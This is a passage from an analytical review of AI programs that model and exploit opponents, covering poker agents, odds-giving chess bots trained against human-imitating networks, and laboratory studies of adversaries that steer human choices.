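- a league of its strongest past versions, which teaches sound play
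- seven or eight scripted players with obvious flaws, such as one that raises 95% of the time and one that nearly always folds
- a wider collection of its own past copies, which have less predictable weaknesses and can read earlier hands too

A transformer first condenses each completed hand, including the actions and any cards shown, into a list of numbers, then compares these lists to produce a description of the session so far. Separate parts of the network handle the current hand, so the researchers could hide the record of completed hands without removing anything else the program needed.

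They tested it in Kuhn poker and in Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row shows the most any strategy could win from each scripted player, averaged across those players.

| Strategy | Leduc, training opponents | Leduc, new opponents | Kuhn, training opponents | Kuhn, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
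| AlphaExploitem with the record hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best possible | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

A version trained only in the league won roughly 0.5 against the training opponents in Leduc poker and 0.03 in Kuhn poker. The league-only version did worse than equilibrium play in Kuhn poker, so comparing AlphaExploitem with it in that game overstates AlphaExploitem's advantage. But AlphaExploitem also won nearly five times as much as equilibrium play in Kuhn poker and more than twice as much in Leduc poker.

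With its record hidden, AlphaExploitem did no better than equilibrium play against new opponents, so its whole advantage depended on reading the opponent. This is strong evidence of exploitation, although some of the new players resembled one from training. That training player raised 95% of the time, and two players in the Leduc test raised 75% and 60% of the time. In Kuhn poker, one of the seven new players followed an equilibrium strategy, so there was nothing to exploit.

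AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc poker, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it plays robustly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a very exploitable player can also break even against equilibrium play, as someone who always plays rock does in rock-paper-scissors. A better test would be to train an adversary that could act like a weak player at first and then change its strategy to beat AlphaExploitem.

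### Alpha-Kitten and the choice of practice opponents

Training against fixed opponents can also make a program worse against strong ones. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested this in two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game in which each player tries not to draw a losing card. Two of the training recipes used a pool of 30 fixed opponents and a growing number of the program's own past copies. They differed only in that one, called A-plus, chose from the fixed opponents alone at least 40% of the time.

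A-plus did best of the five recipes against all four outside opponents. Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, won 7.3% of their games against A-plus agents and 14.8% against agents from the otherwise identical recipe. A-plus agents also had the highest win rates against a random player and a simple rule-based program. But in a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, the three from A-plus finished 16th, 17th and 20th.

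The random player and the rule-based program were both in A-plus's training pool, so only the language models were new to it. Neither language model played well, and Qwen3-30B won exactly half of its games against the random player. All three A-plus agents were saved copies from a single training run, which makes it hard to rule out chance.

Unlike AlphaExploitem, these agents have no record of earlier games and cannot adjust to a particular opponent. Their results show that the opponents a program practices against affect whom it can beat, but not that it learned to identify anyone's mistakes. A program trained against a varied pool of opponents might do better against ordinary people than its rank among other programs suggests, but Ananda Kumar did not test the agents against people.

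### The Alberta programs against professionals

In July 2007, the Alberta group's programs, under the shared name Polaris, played limit hold'em against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. In each of four sessions, Laak and Eslami played 500 hands apiece in separate rooms. The program at one table received the cards that the human received at the other, so much of the luck cancelled out when the organisers added the results. Johanson also gives estimates from a statistical method that removes more of the luck.

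| Session | Polaris's approach | Result for Polaris, in big blinds | Estimate with less luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equilibrium play | +7 | +5 |
| 2 | Aggressive play, close to equilibrium | +92.5 | +126 |
| 3 | Choosing among several strategies | −82 | +83 |
| 4 | Equilibrium play | −57 | +57 |

The third session came closest to testing opponent modelling. The researchers used the previous day's hands to pick three strategies for each table from a set of ten, and the program chose among the three during play. The set for Laak's table had an equilibrium strategy and two restricted Nash responses. The set for Eslami's had two equilibrium strategies and the aggressive one from the second session.

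Laak won 145.5 big blinds and Eslami lost 63.5. This result does not show that modelling failed, because a software error let Polaris learn and change strategy only after hands in which the players showed their cards. The adjusted estimate also suggests that Polaris played better than its opponents and was unlucky. But the score combines all the strategies, so it cannot show whether the restricted Nash responses won more than equilibrium play would have.

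The aggressive strategy had the best result. It used the same kind of bonus for winning hands as the group's 2008 program, and did not depend on observing Laak or Eslami. Johanson expected it to make people's errors more expensive by forcing them to make more decisions for larger pots. One session is too short to confirm this. Results in limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about 6 big blinds per hand, so the total over 1,000 ordinary hands has a standard deviation of about 190 big blinds. Giving both sides the same cards reduces that figure, but less than usual here because Laak and Eslami had different styles.

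The professionals also reacted to the possibility that the program was learning. During the first session, Eslami wondered aloud whether Polaris would adapt to him, although it was playing a fixed strategy. Johanson thought this uncertainty helped Polaris. If so, a program can benefit when people think it might learn to exploit them, even if it doesn't.

Ten years later, Libratus used professionals' bets mainly to repair its own strategy, so its victory does not show whether modelling opponents helps against people either. Researchers could test this directly by hiding the record of earlier hands from a program in half of its games against people. If a person were as exploitable as PsOpti4, modelling would add 0.049 big blinds per hand. Detecting that difference reliably in limit hold'em would take about 235,000 hands with the record and as many without it, unless the researchers corrected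 for some of the luck.

Leduc poker would be an easier place to start, because the differences were much larger. AlphaExploitem's results there still provide little evidence about play against people, because its scripted opponents never react to being exploited. One of the new Kuhn players changes style every 50 hands, but it does so regardless of what the program does. A person might stop making a mistake after losing a few pots, or make it on purpose early in a match. Murgoci and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to write a suitable set of flawed players for a game as large as Texas hold'em.

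### Entering a person's errors into a solver

Commercial poker software lets people supply the opponent model themselves. Solvers such as PioSOLVER and GTO Wizard compute near-equilibrium strategies for a given situation, and their node locking feature lets the user fix the opponent's strategy at a chosen point. A user might specify that an opponent folds to large final bets 70% of the time, and the solver then finds an equilibrium for the rest of the game given that habit.

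This is like a data-biased response with complete confidence at one decision point and none anywhere else. The solver models an opponent who plays perfectly apart from the locked habit and who adjusts to make up for it, for example by reaching the final bet with stronger hands. Someone who folds too often probably does not adjust this way, so the solver may underestimate the profit from bluffing earlier in the hand. It may also recommend far too many bluffs if the user has misjudged the opponent, because it cannot check the 70% figure.

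## Chess engines trained against imitations of human players

The poker agents that learned to exploit flawed opponents have played very few people. In chess, a group of volunteers has trained engines against imitations of human players and put them on Lichess, a free website where anyone can play them. The engines grew out of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. They start each game without one or more pieces, which chess players call giving odds. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that these odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025. Its author, Larry Kaufman, is a grandmaster who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, and many of the results in this section come from him.

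Odds games, in which the engine starts with less material than its opponent, are useful for studying exploitation because the engine cannot win them by sound play alone. A perfect player with an extra rook would always win, so whenever the engine wins or draws, the person has made mistakes. But the engine may not have caused those mistakes, since any strong engine can give a beginner a rook and still win.

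### Why ordinary engines play badly a piece down

In a position that is lost against perfect play, every legal move has the same value, so equilibrium theory gives no reason to prefer a move that sets the opponent a difficult problem over one that gives up another piece.

In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Brunetti and Kaufman (2024) disagreed about a position of this kind. Black could give up a rook or make a king move that allowed a forced checkmate, and was lost either way. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook because the king move could lose at once. Kaufman preferred the king move because the checkmate required a sacrifice that even a grandmaster might miss, while anyone would take the rook. He preferred a 1% chance of saving the game to a 0.001% chance.

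Real engines are imperfect, so they rate some losing moves above others, but those differences can fade as they search further. Leela's ordinary search works like KataGo's and spends more of its time on whichever replies turn out best for the opponent. The longer it examines a trap, the more of its search time goes to the one reply that defeats the trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested this with a bot that played without its queen against a fixed opponent. The bot won 23% of games when searching 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. The developers therefore limited the bots' search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

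### Contempt

The first remedy was contempt, a setting that specifies how much weaker the opponent is than the engine. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, assuming both sides play equally well. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how contempt adjusts these estimates for a gap in rating. The first knight-odds bot used ratings of 3300 for itself and 2800 for its opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*.

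Under the standard rating formula, a player with an advantage of d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 500-point rating advantage gives an expected score of about 95% from an even position. The same formula shows, in simplified form, how contempt works in a bad position. Suppose the engine would score 1% against an equal opponent in one position and 0.1% in another. An ordinary search would rate both as almost exactly lost. Shifting the estimates by 500 points raises them to about 15% and 2%, a large enough difference for the engine to clearly favor the first.

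Contempt does not account for which mistakes people make. It adjusts two positions equally if their estimated chances are the same, even if a person would find one much harder to play. It also does not change which moves the network prioritizes for examination, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions.

At larger handicaps, contempt alone worked badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network had particular trouble when bishops were missing. It evaluated positions as if the bishops were still on the board, and did not account for the pawn weaknesses that their absence created. The network had learned from ordinary games, which almost never start with bishops missing.

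### Networks trained against human-like opponents

The second change was to train new networks on odds games. The developers needed an opponent that made human mistakes and could play hundreds of thousands of games, so they used models that imitate human players. The best known is Maia, a family of chess networks that learned from online games to predict the move a person of a given rating would make. Kaufman says the group began with the networks Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and later made its own.

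In the same discussion, Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, explains that a version of Leela plays with a piece missing against the human-like network, which has all its pieces. The two never swap colours, so a network trained on their games learns strong play for one colour and human-like play for the other. It can then search for moves that people are likely to miss. Because the developers started from a strong existing network, they needed only about 100,000 games at first and later around 400,000. Kaufman estimates that starting from nothing would have taken millions.

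Kaufman also tests new networks and settings, mainly against human-like networks of suitable strength, and keeps the versions that score better. The bots were therefore both trained and selected against programs before they played the public.

### Search-contempt

Even with a trained network, a long search would still find the opponent's best reply and abandon the trap. The third change, devised by Ameya Joshi and added to the bots in February 2025, stops the search from improving the opponent's play.

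On the engine's own turns, the search works as before. On the opponent's turns, it works as before only until it has explored a set number of continuations from that position. It then freezes the shares in which it has explored each reply. From that point on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions:

probability of exploring a reply = visits to that reply when the search froze / total visits when it froze

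For example, suppose the engine is considering a trap and the limit is 10 visits. In those visits, it has explored the natural reply, capturing a pawn, 7 times and the correct defence 3 times. The engine would score 60% after the capture and 5% after the defence. An ordinary search would devote nearly all its later visits to the defence, so the trap's value would fall towards 5%. Search-contempt keeps the shares at 70% and 30%, so the trap is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 = 43.5%. A quiet move that scores 20% against any reply would therefore rank above the trap in an ordinary search but below it in search-contempt.

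The frozen replies come from the bot's own network, not from Maia. That network has learned to predict human moves for the side with the extra piece. The Go adversary's search similarly sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's network, but the chess bot samples from an approximation of human players.

Joshi's tests at queen odds show how much this mattered against the fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
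|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi also reports that the bots gained about 150 rating points against people online, enough to turn an even score into about 70%.

The method can also choose plainly bad moves. In one position from Joshi's experiments, White could keep the game level with a rook move or push a pawn to the sixth rank. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the rook move was worth 0. The network's initial evaluation of the position after the pawn push was slightly higher, at 0.004, but a full search put it at −0.82, close to lost. With a limit of only five visits, search-contempt barely went beyond the initial evaluation and chose the pawn push.

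In that game, the engine was playing a copy of itself. Against a person, the push works only if the person misjudges the position in the same way. McGowan says the bots now use part of each search for ordinary checking to prevent the worst blunders.

*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, Kaufman and others, 2025) includes the moves of a January 2025 game, played before the bots had search-contempt, in which a gamble worked on a person. The bot had no queen, and its opponent was a titled player with one minute for the whole game. On move 18, the bot offered a pawn. The opponent took it with a knight, then moved the knight deeper into the bot's position to attack a rook, and the bot moved the rook away. The opponent could have safely moved the knight back and attacked the rook again. Instead, the opponent moved a rook to prepare an attack on the bot's king, and the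 bot retreated a bishop, which left the knight without a safe square. The bot won the knight, then a rook for a knight, and the opponent resigned on move 32.

### Results against people

The table gives the best-documented matches. The times are each player's starting allowance plus the time added after every move.

| Date | Bot plays without | Opponent | Time | Bot's result | Bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
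| 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses | 44% |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8 wins, 1 draw | 94% |
| Spring 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss | 88% |
| Summer 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
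| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| March 2026 | Queen (opponent without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14 points from 34 games | 41% |

All the named opponents are grandmasters. The Lenderman match was unofficial, but *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives a useful comparison with Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine that had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters at the same speed.

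The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura lost his knight-odds match by 14 points to 2. He won the first game and later lost ten in a row. He still did better than his peers. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reported that players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win.

The Jerusalem event is the best evidence at slow time controls. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes strong players competing for prize money, paid for wins and draws, at a chess club where cheating would have been difficult. Most of them played on real boards. The bot moved at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once. It scored 71%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so its expected score against this group was very probably above 50%. The players' average rating was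 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player or a minor titleholder. Many of them were aged between 12 and 23 and may have been underrated.

The players who lost seldom made obvious blunders. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with more than 90%. The bot usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by the player made the game close.

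In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, mostly with three minutes per player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Titled players played over 400 more games before Xiong, one of the world's best at blitz, won the prize. Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32. Kaufman later opened a similar challenge against a bot without its knights, and predicted that winning it would again take a player who had been rated above 2700.

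### Unfamiliar positions, weaker opponents and the clock

These results could have at least three causes: the bots may evaluate odds positions more accurately than ordinary engines, they may exploit human mistakes, or people may run short of time.

Training on odds games would help a bot against a person, an engine or a copy of itself, because the network learns not to play as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The skill also carries over between handicaps. In July 2025 the developers gave one bot a network trained for rook odds. Kaufman estimates in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that this made the bot about 100 points stronger when it played without two knights, two bishops or various other combinations of pieces.

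After Nakamura's rook-odds match, another player suggested that the bot's refusal to trade pieces worked on people but probably not on engines. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disagreed, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent. He added that the odds bots do far better than ordinary engines against bots trained on human games, and still clearly better, though probably by less, against traditional engines. Some of what the odds bots learned is therefore general skill at playing from behind, so the lack of a model of people does not fully explain why ordinary engines fail at odds.

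Time pressure also explains much of the rook-odds bot's success. Kaufman compared its blitz results against top grandmasters with its results in classical games in Jerusalem. It performed at about 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games, although it moved quickly in both. Giving people more time therefore lowered its performance rating by almost 600 points. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better in classical games than in blitz, so most of the drop would probably have occurred in ordinary chess as well. The comparison is rough because the two groups of players differed so much in strength.

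In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected that blitz results prove nothing because people make so many careless errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bots would perform several hundred points lower in long games. He thought people lost partly through tactical blunders and partly because the bot outplayed them, and that losing with an extra queen usually took a fairly obvious blunder. The results at one minute per player are the hardest to interpret. Before search-contempt, the queen-odds bot won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 at that speed against very highly rated players, but some of them may have lost because they could not move the pieces fast enough.

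The bots probably did not learn to target time trouble itself. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that Maia does not know the time control, so it cannot make more mistakes as the clock runs down. Jerusalem also shows that the bots can still win when people have plenty of time.

The best evidence of exploitation comes from the switch to search-contempt, which changes only how the engine expects its opponent to reply. Comparing results before and after the switch is therefore close to turning a program's predictions off and on against the same opponent. In Joshi's experiment, the bot's win rate at 800 positions per move rose from 35% to 58% with a similar amount of computation. Better knowledge of odds positions cannot explain the increase, and neither can time pressure, since the opponent was a program.

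The reported gain of 150 points against people fits this explanation. But Joshi does not say how many games it came from or who played them, and the opponents may have differed before and after the change. The method should also work against any opponent who misjudges the same positions, whether or not the mistakes are typically human.

### From contempt alone to trained networks

Even with contempt alone, a crude assumption about the opponent, the early knight-odds bot won 178 games and drew 2 against strong players at one minute plus one second per move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. In blitz, it performed at about 2700 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, so a top grandmaster could expect a close match. A little over a year later, top-50 players could barely score against it at similar speeds.

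Kaufman says that the trained networks were much stronger than Leela with contempt. The timing supports this, since Lenderman and Caruana both lost heavily to bots that had a trained network but not yet search-contempt. Other things had also changed by the time Nakamura played. Kaufman had written special openings for the bots and tuned their settings for each handicap. During Benjamin's match, he raised the search limit from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000, and the bot did not lose to Benjamin again. Later bots also had faster graphics processors and tables of perfect endgame play. The bots improved greatly overall, but the match results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the human-like training partners.

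Kaufman sees little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving the same odds to a human-like bot of equal strength in ordinary chess. When the queen-odds bot received a larger network in December 2025, it gained about 50 points against other bots, and the first results against people suggested a similar or larger gain, though a regular opponent of the bot replied that he had noticed no change. If Kaufman's observations are right, an advantage measured on imitations predicts the advantage over people fairly well, but he does not give the number of games behind either observation.

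### People who learned to beat the bots

A bot that relies on predicted mistakes is vulnerable to people who do not make them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that the bots learned from a model of many people's combined play and do not adapt to individuals. Some people, however, have adapted to the bots.

*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player beat the knight-odds bot. He had noticed that it plays ordinary openings, which suits it in closed positions but is risky in sharp ones. By trial and error, he steered it into an old gambit that he had once written about for a chess yearbook, and after several failed attempts he won. The endgame was still hard, taking him dozens of moves to win even though he was three pawns ahead.

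Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated only about 2080 on Lichess, found a simpler method against the rook-odds bot. He blocked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn by repetition. One of these games lasted 125 moves. He drew 5 of 14 games this way and lost the other 9. Against the queen-for-knight bot, he drew 9 of 10 games.

Kaufman explains that the bot is set to assume its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it often accepts a draw by early repetition when it is still well behind. Against a weaker player, it would do better to play on. In Jerusalem, weaker players took such draws and stronger ones tried to win, which may be why the bot performed better against the stronger players.

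Practice seems to help the best players as well. Xiong had a losing record on his first day in the queen-for-knight challenge, and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had prepared him for it. In October 2025, Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, predicted in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* that top players who scored 50% against an engine in classical games would learn from the experience and do better in a rematch. He thought that no engine would ever be able to give top players a full knight at classical speed. Benjamin's win partly supports him, although it was close and came before search-contempt.

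People have a limited ability to learn to beat the bot, at least in the short run. Nakamura's only win at knight odds came in the first of his 16 games. One international master lost 169 of 177 games, mostly blitz, to the same bot.

The large online samples also have problems. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* examines downloaded games of the bot that offers the widest choice of handicaps, and concludes that they probably make it look too strong. People who start winning tend to stop or move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing often carry on. Many copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. A commenter adds that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch. At one handicap, a single user who had played more than a thousand games distorted the results for a rating group.

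### The missing control

These bots are the clearest case so far of exploitation that was learned from imitations and works on real people. They trained and passed their tests against programs that copy human play, and then beat people who had no part in the training. The Go adversaries' skill, by contrast, did not work even against novices. This is probably because human-like networks make mistakes that people also make, while people do not share KataGo's blindness to rings. Online selection effects cannot explain the results in Jerusalem, where everyone played by arrangement and for money.

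The Jerusalem matches did not test standard Leela or Stockfish, another leading engine, playing without a rook, so it is unclear how much of the 71% a normal engine would have scored. Komodo Dragon's earlier matches are a weak comparison because they involved a different engine and different grandmasters.

A better experiment would need two controls. One would be standard Leela with the same handicap and clock, and the other would be a network trained on as many odds games, but against a strong engine instead of a human-like one. If the odds bot scored higher against people than the second control did, the difference would have to come from what it learned about human play rather than from familiarity with the starting position. The same people should play all three, without knowing which was which, at both blitz and classical speeds.

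Detecting the effect of human-like training would take far fewer games in chess than in poker, because chess has no randomly dealt cards. If the training added 150 rating points, about 60 to 80 games with each version would usually be enough to detect the gain at a given speed. The knight-odds bot has played nearly 200 games in one day.

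## Adversaries tested on people in laboratory games

The chess odds bots learned from imitations of people and then beat real people, but nobody has compared them with a suitable control. Such comparisons are easier in simple laboratory games, which take minutes and can involve hundreds of people recruited online. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same two-stage method as the chess developers in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In two of their three tasks, they measured an adversary's effect on both the imitation and real people, and comparing the two shows how much of its advantage transferred.

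### From recordings to an adversary

The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network on recordings of people doing a task under normal conditions. After each choice, the network updates a running summary of past events with what the person chose, what reward they got and what they see next. It then estimates the probability of each possible next choice.

Next, the researchers froze this network and trained an adversary against it by trial and error. The adversary controls part of what the simulated player experiences, such as which choices earn a reward, and scores points when the player behaves as the researchers want. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than human volunteers could provide.

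Finally, the adversary played against new people. In two of the tasks, the imitation network tracked each person's real choices, and the adversary used the network's summary of that person to choose its next move.

| Task and measure | People imitated | New people | Effect on the imitation | Effect on people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options: choices of the target | 484 | 157 | 76.4% | 70% | 50% if neither option is favoured |
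| Withholding a response: errors | 770 | 139 | Not reported | 11.7 | 9.5 with random order |
| Trust game: adversary's earnings | 232 | 209 | Slightly stronger than on people | Higher than comparison | Random repayments |
| Trust game: gap between the players' earnings | 232 | 155 | Slightly stronger than on people | Smaller than comparison | Random repayments |

All four effects on people were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001.

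### Choosing between two options

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face if they earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. It tried to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply give the target more rewards. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had introduced the task for a competition in influencing choices, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained their imitation network on data from that work.

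The adversary raised the target's share 26.4 points above an even split with the imitation network and 20 points with people, so about three quarters of the effect transferred. The researchers suggest that some of the loss came from differences between the people they imitated and the people they tested.

In simulations, the adversary mainly hid the other square's rewards by assigning them when the player was unlikely to choose it. It often rewarded choices of the target square repeatedly at first, then only occasionally once the player had settled on it. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, and the adversary put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

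Like the Go adversaries, each of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries had mostly learned the weaknesses of its own training opponent. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that adjusts its estimate of each option's value after every result. It got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human imitation got an imitation of Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

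The researchers did not test the Q-learning adversary on people. That would have been the most useful control, because the two adversaries differed mainly in whether they had trained against human-like choices.

The trained adversary could also be compared with hand-designed methods. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one called RaCaS, an entry in the competition, which tested the entries on 3,521 people. RaCaS rewards the target side in a regular pattern, with gaps that grow from one choice to four, and suspends the pattern when the person picks the other side. Testing RaCaS and the trained adversary on people from the same pool would show whether imitating people improves on a good rule of thumb.

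### Withholding a response

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. It chose the order to cause as many mistakes as possible, with no information about how the current person was responding.

The adversary spread the rare shapes throughout the task but put more of them near the end, when people in the original recordings had made more mistakes. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, because people would have had to stay alert for only a short time.

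People made about 23% more errors when the adversary set the order than when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase modest but note that the adversary had limited means of causing errors. They collected the two sets of data at different times, so differences between the participants could explain some of the increase.

### The trust game

The third task was a game of ten rounds between an investor and a trustee. The investor receives 20 units each round and can send any amount to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee then decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of what it received.

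Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it might return as much as 75% to encourage them.

Another adversary was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. When a person invested 10 units, for example, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, leaving each player with about 20. The same training method could therefore help people or exploit them, depending on the goal.

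Random repayment is a weak comparison for the selfish adversary. On average, a random trustee returns half of what it receives, so a trustee could probably earn more by keeping a larger share, without predicting anyone's behaviour. A fairer test would include a simple rule, such as returning 40% in every round except the last.

### A simpler model of the same attacks

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies adversaries of this kind in the two-option task and the task of withholding a response. It uses recurrent networks with only four internal units, small enough to map how the predicted preference changes from one choice to the next. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten and eight units for the networks that imitated people in these tasks.

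The smaller networks have fixed points, where the preference would settle if the same event kept happening. In the two-option task, the fixed point for choosing one option without reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log odds under an adversary, or from a probability of about 44% to about 75%. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond over the whole task instead of manipulating one choice at a time.

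They also report that 36% of people resisted the adversary, and that these people had been nearly indifferent at baseline. A person's baseline fixed point correlated with their susceptibility at −0.60. But if susceptibility means the change from that baseline, random error in the baseline would by itself produce a negative correlation, because anyone whose baseline was too low by chance would seem to rise more later.

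George and colleagues propose using the method to detect manipulation. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record and look for fixed points outside the normal range.

### Prediction against equilibrium play

Unlike these experiments, *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (Veksler, Buchler and colleagues, 2020) compared an opponent model with equilibrium play, using a game in which people attacked and a program defended. Each person played 50 rounds, choosing one of four attacks in each and earning five cents for every success. The table gives the probability that an attack succeeds.

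| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

At equilibrium, the attacker chooses all four attacks equally often, and the defender uses the four defences about 27%, 24%, 27% and 21% of the time. Half of all attacks then succeed. A defender who correctly guesses the next attack can cut its chance of success to 10% or 15%.

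The researchers assigned 40 people to each of four defenders. One kept to a fixed strategy and another played the optimal mixture. The other two tracked each person's experience and predicted which attack that person currently preferred. After every round, they updated the value U of the attack the person had used:

new U = U + α × (R − U)

R is the result, and α sets how quickly the person is assumed to learn. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and α is 0.2, an attack valued at 0.5 drops to 0.4 after it fails. One tracking defender used the same α for everyone, and the other kept adjusting α to fit each person.

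Veksler and colleagues measured how often each defender chose the best defence against the attack it faced. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The fixed defender did significantly worse than that because people learned to get around it. The defender using the optimal mixture did no better or worse than guessing. The tracking defenders did significantly better, by about 7 percentage points with the same α for everyone and 5 with an individual α.

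This is some of the most direct evidence that modelling human opponents can work better than equilibrium play, but the advantage was small. If the defenders' wrong guesses were spread evenly, 7 extra points would have lowered the success rate of attacks from 50% to about 46.5%. Defenders would have stopped about 7% more attacks, less than the 10% to 50% that the group's earlier simulations had predicted.

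People also became harder to predict when they faced a defender that predicted their choices. In its last 20 rounds against each person, the defender with an individual α correctly predicted at least 40% of choices for only 10 of the 40 people. Guessing would reach 40% for about four people.

Veksler and colleagues suggest that some people learned to anticipate the program's predictions and do the opposite, but the evidence for this is weak. One person avoided the predicted attack 20 times in a row. The probability of a given person doing this by chance is about 0.3%, but the probability that at least one of 40 people would is about 12%. Five people matched the predictions no more than 10% of the time, and chance alone would produce three or four such people.

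For the first 30 rounds of a follow-up experiment, defenders hid their ability to predict people's choices by playing either the optimal mixture or a fixed strategy. After the optimal mixture, the defender could predict at least 40% of choices for 25 out of 40 people. After the fixed strategy, it could do so for 32 people. Both versions chose the best defence significantly more often than the defender that had predicted from the start.

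The result after the fixed strategy may not have required much modelling. People had already spent 30 rounds looking for an attack that worked, and many probably kept using the one they found. A defender that expected them to repeat their last successful attack might have done nearly as well.

### Rock-paper-scissors and random play

A player must choose at random to be completely unpredictable. But earlier research had often found that people repeat choices that win and abandon choices that lose. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, tested this in two rock-paper-scissors experiments with 40 people each. Each person played two blocks of 90 rounds against a computer that chose at random and two against a computer that followed a predictable pattern.

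Against the random computer, people as a group showed no significant tendency to repeat or change their choice after a win, loss or draw, but they chose rock slightly too often. In the second experiment, rock made up 35.7% of choices and scissors 31.8%, so an opponent who always played paper would have gained only about four points per 100 rounds.

Individuals were less random than the group average suggests. In each block against the random computer, between 29 and 33 of the 40 people departed significantly from random play after at least one type of result. Chance would produce this in fewer than half. Some people tended to repeat a winning choice and others to change it, so their habits partly cancelled out in the average. A program might therefore gain more by tracking individuals than by targeting the average person, whose play would offer little to exploit.

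The random computer did not exploit anyone, so the study does not show how people would respond to an opponent that did. People may also have played more randomly because they knew that each opponent's way of playing would be revealed at the end.

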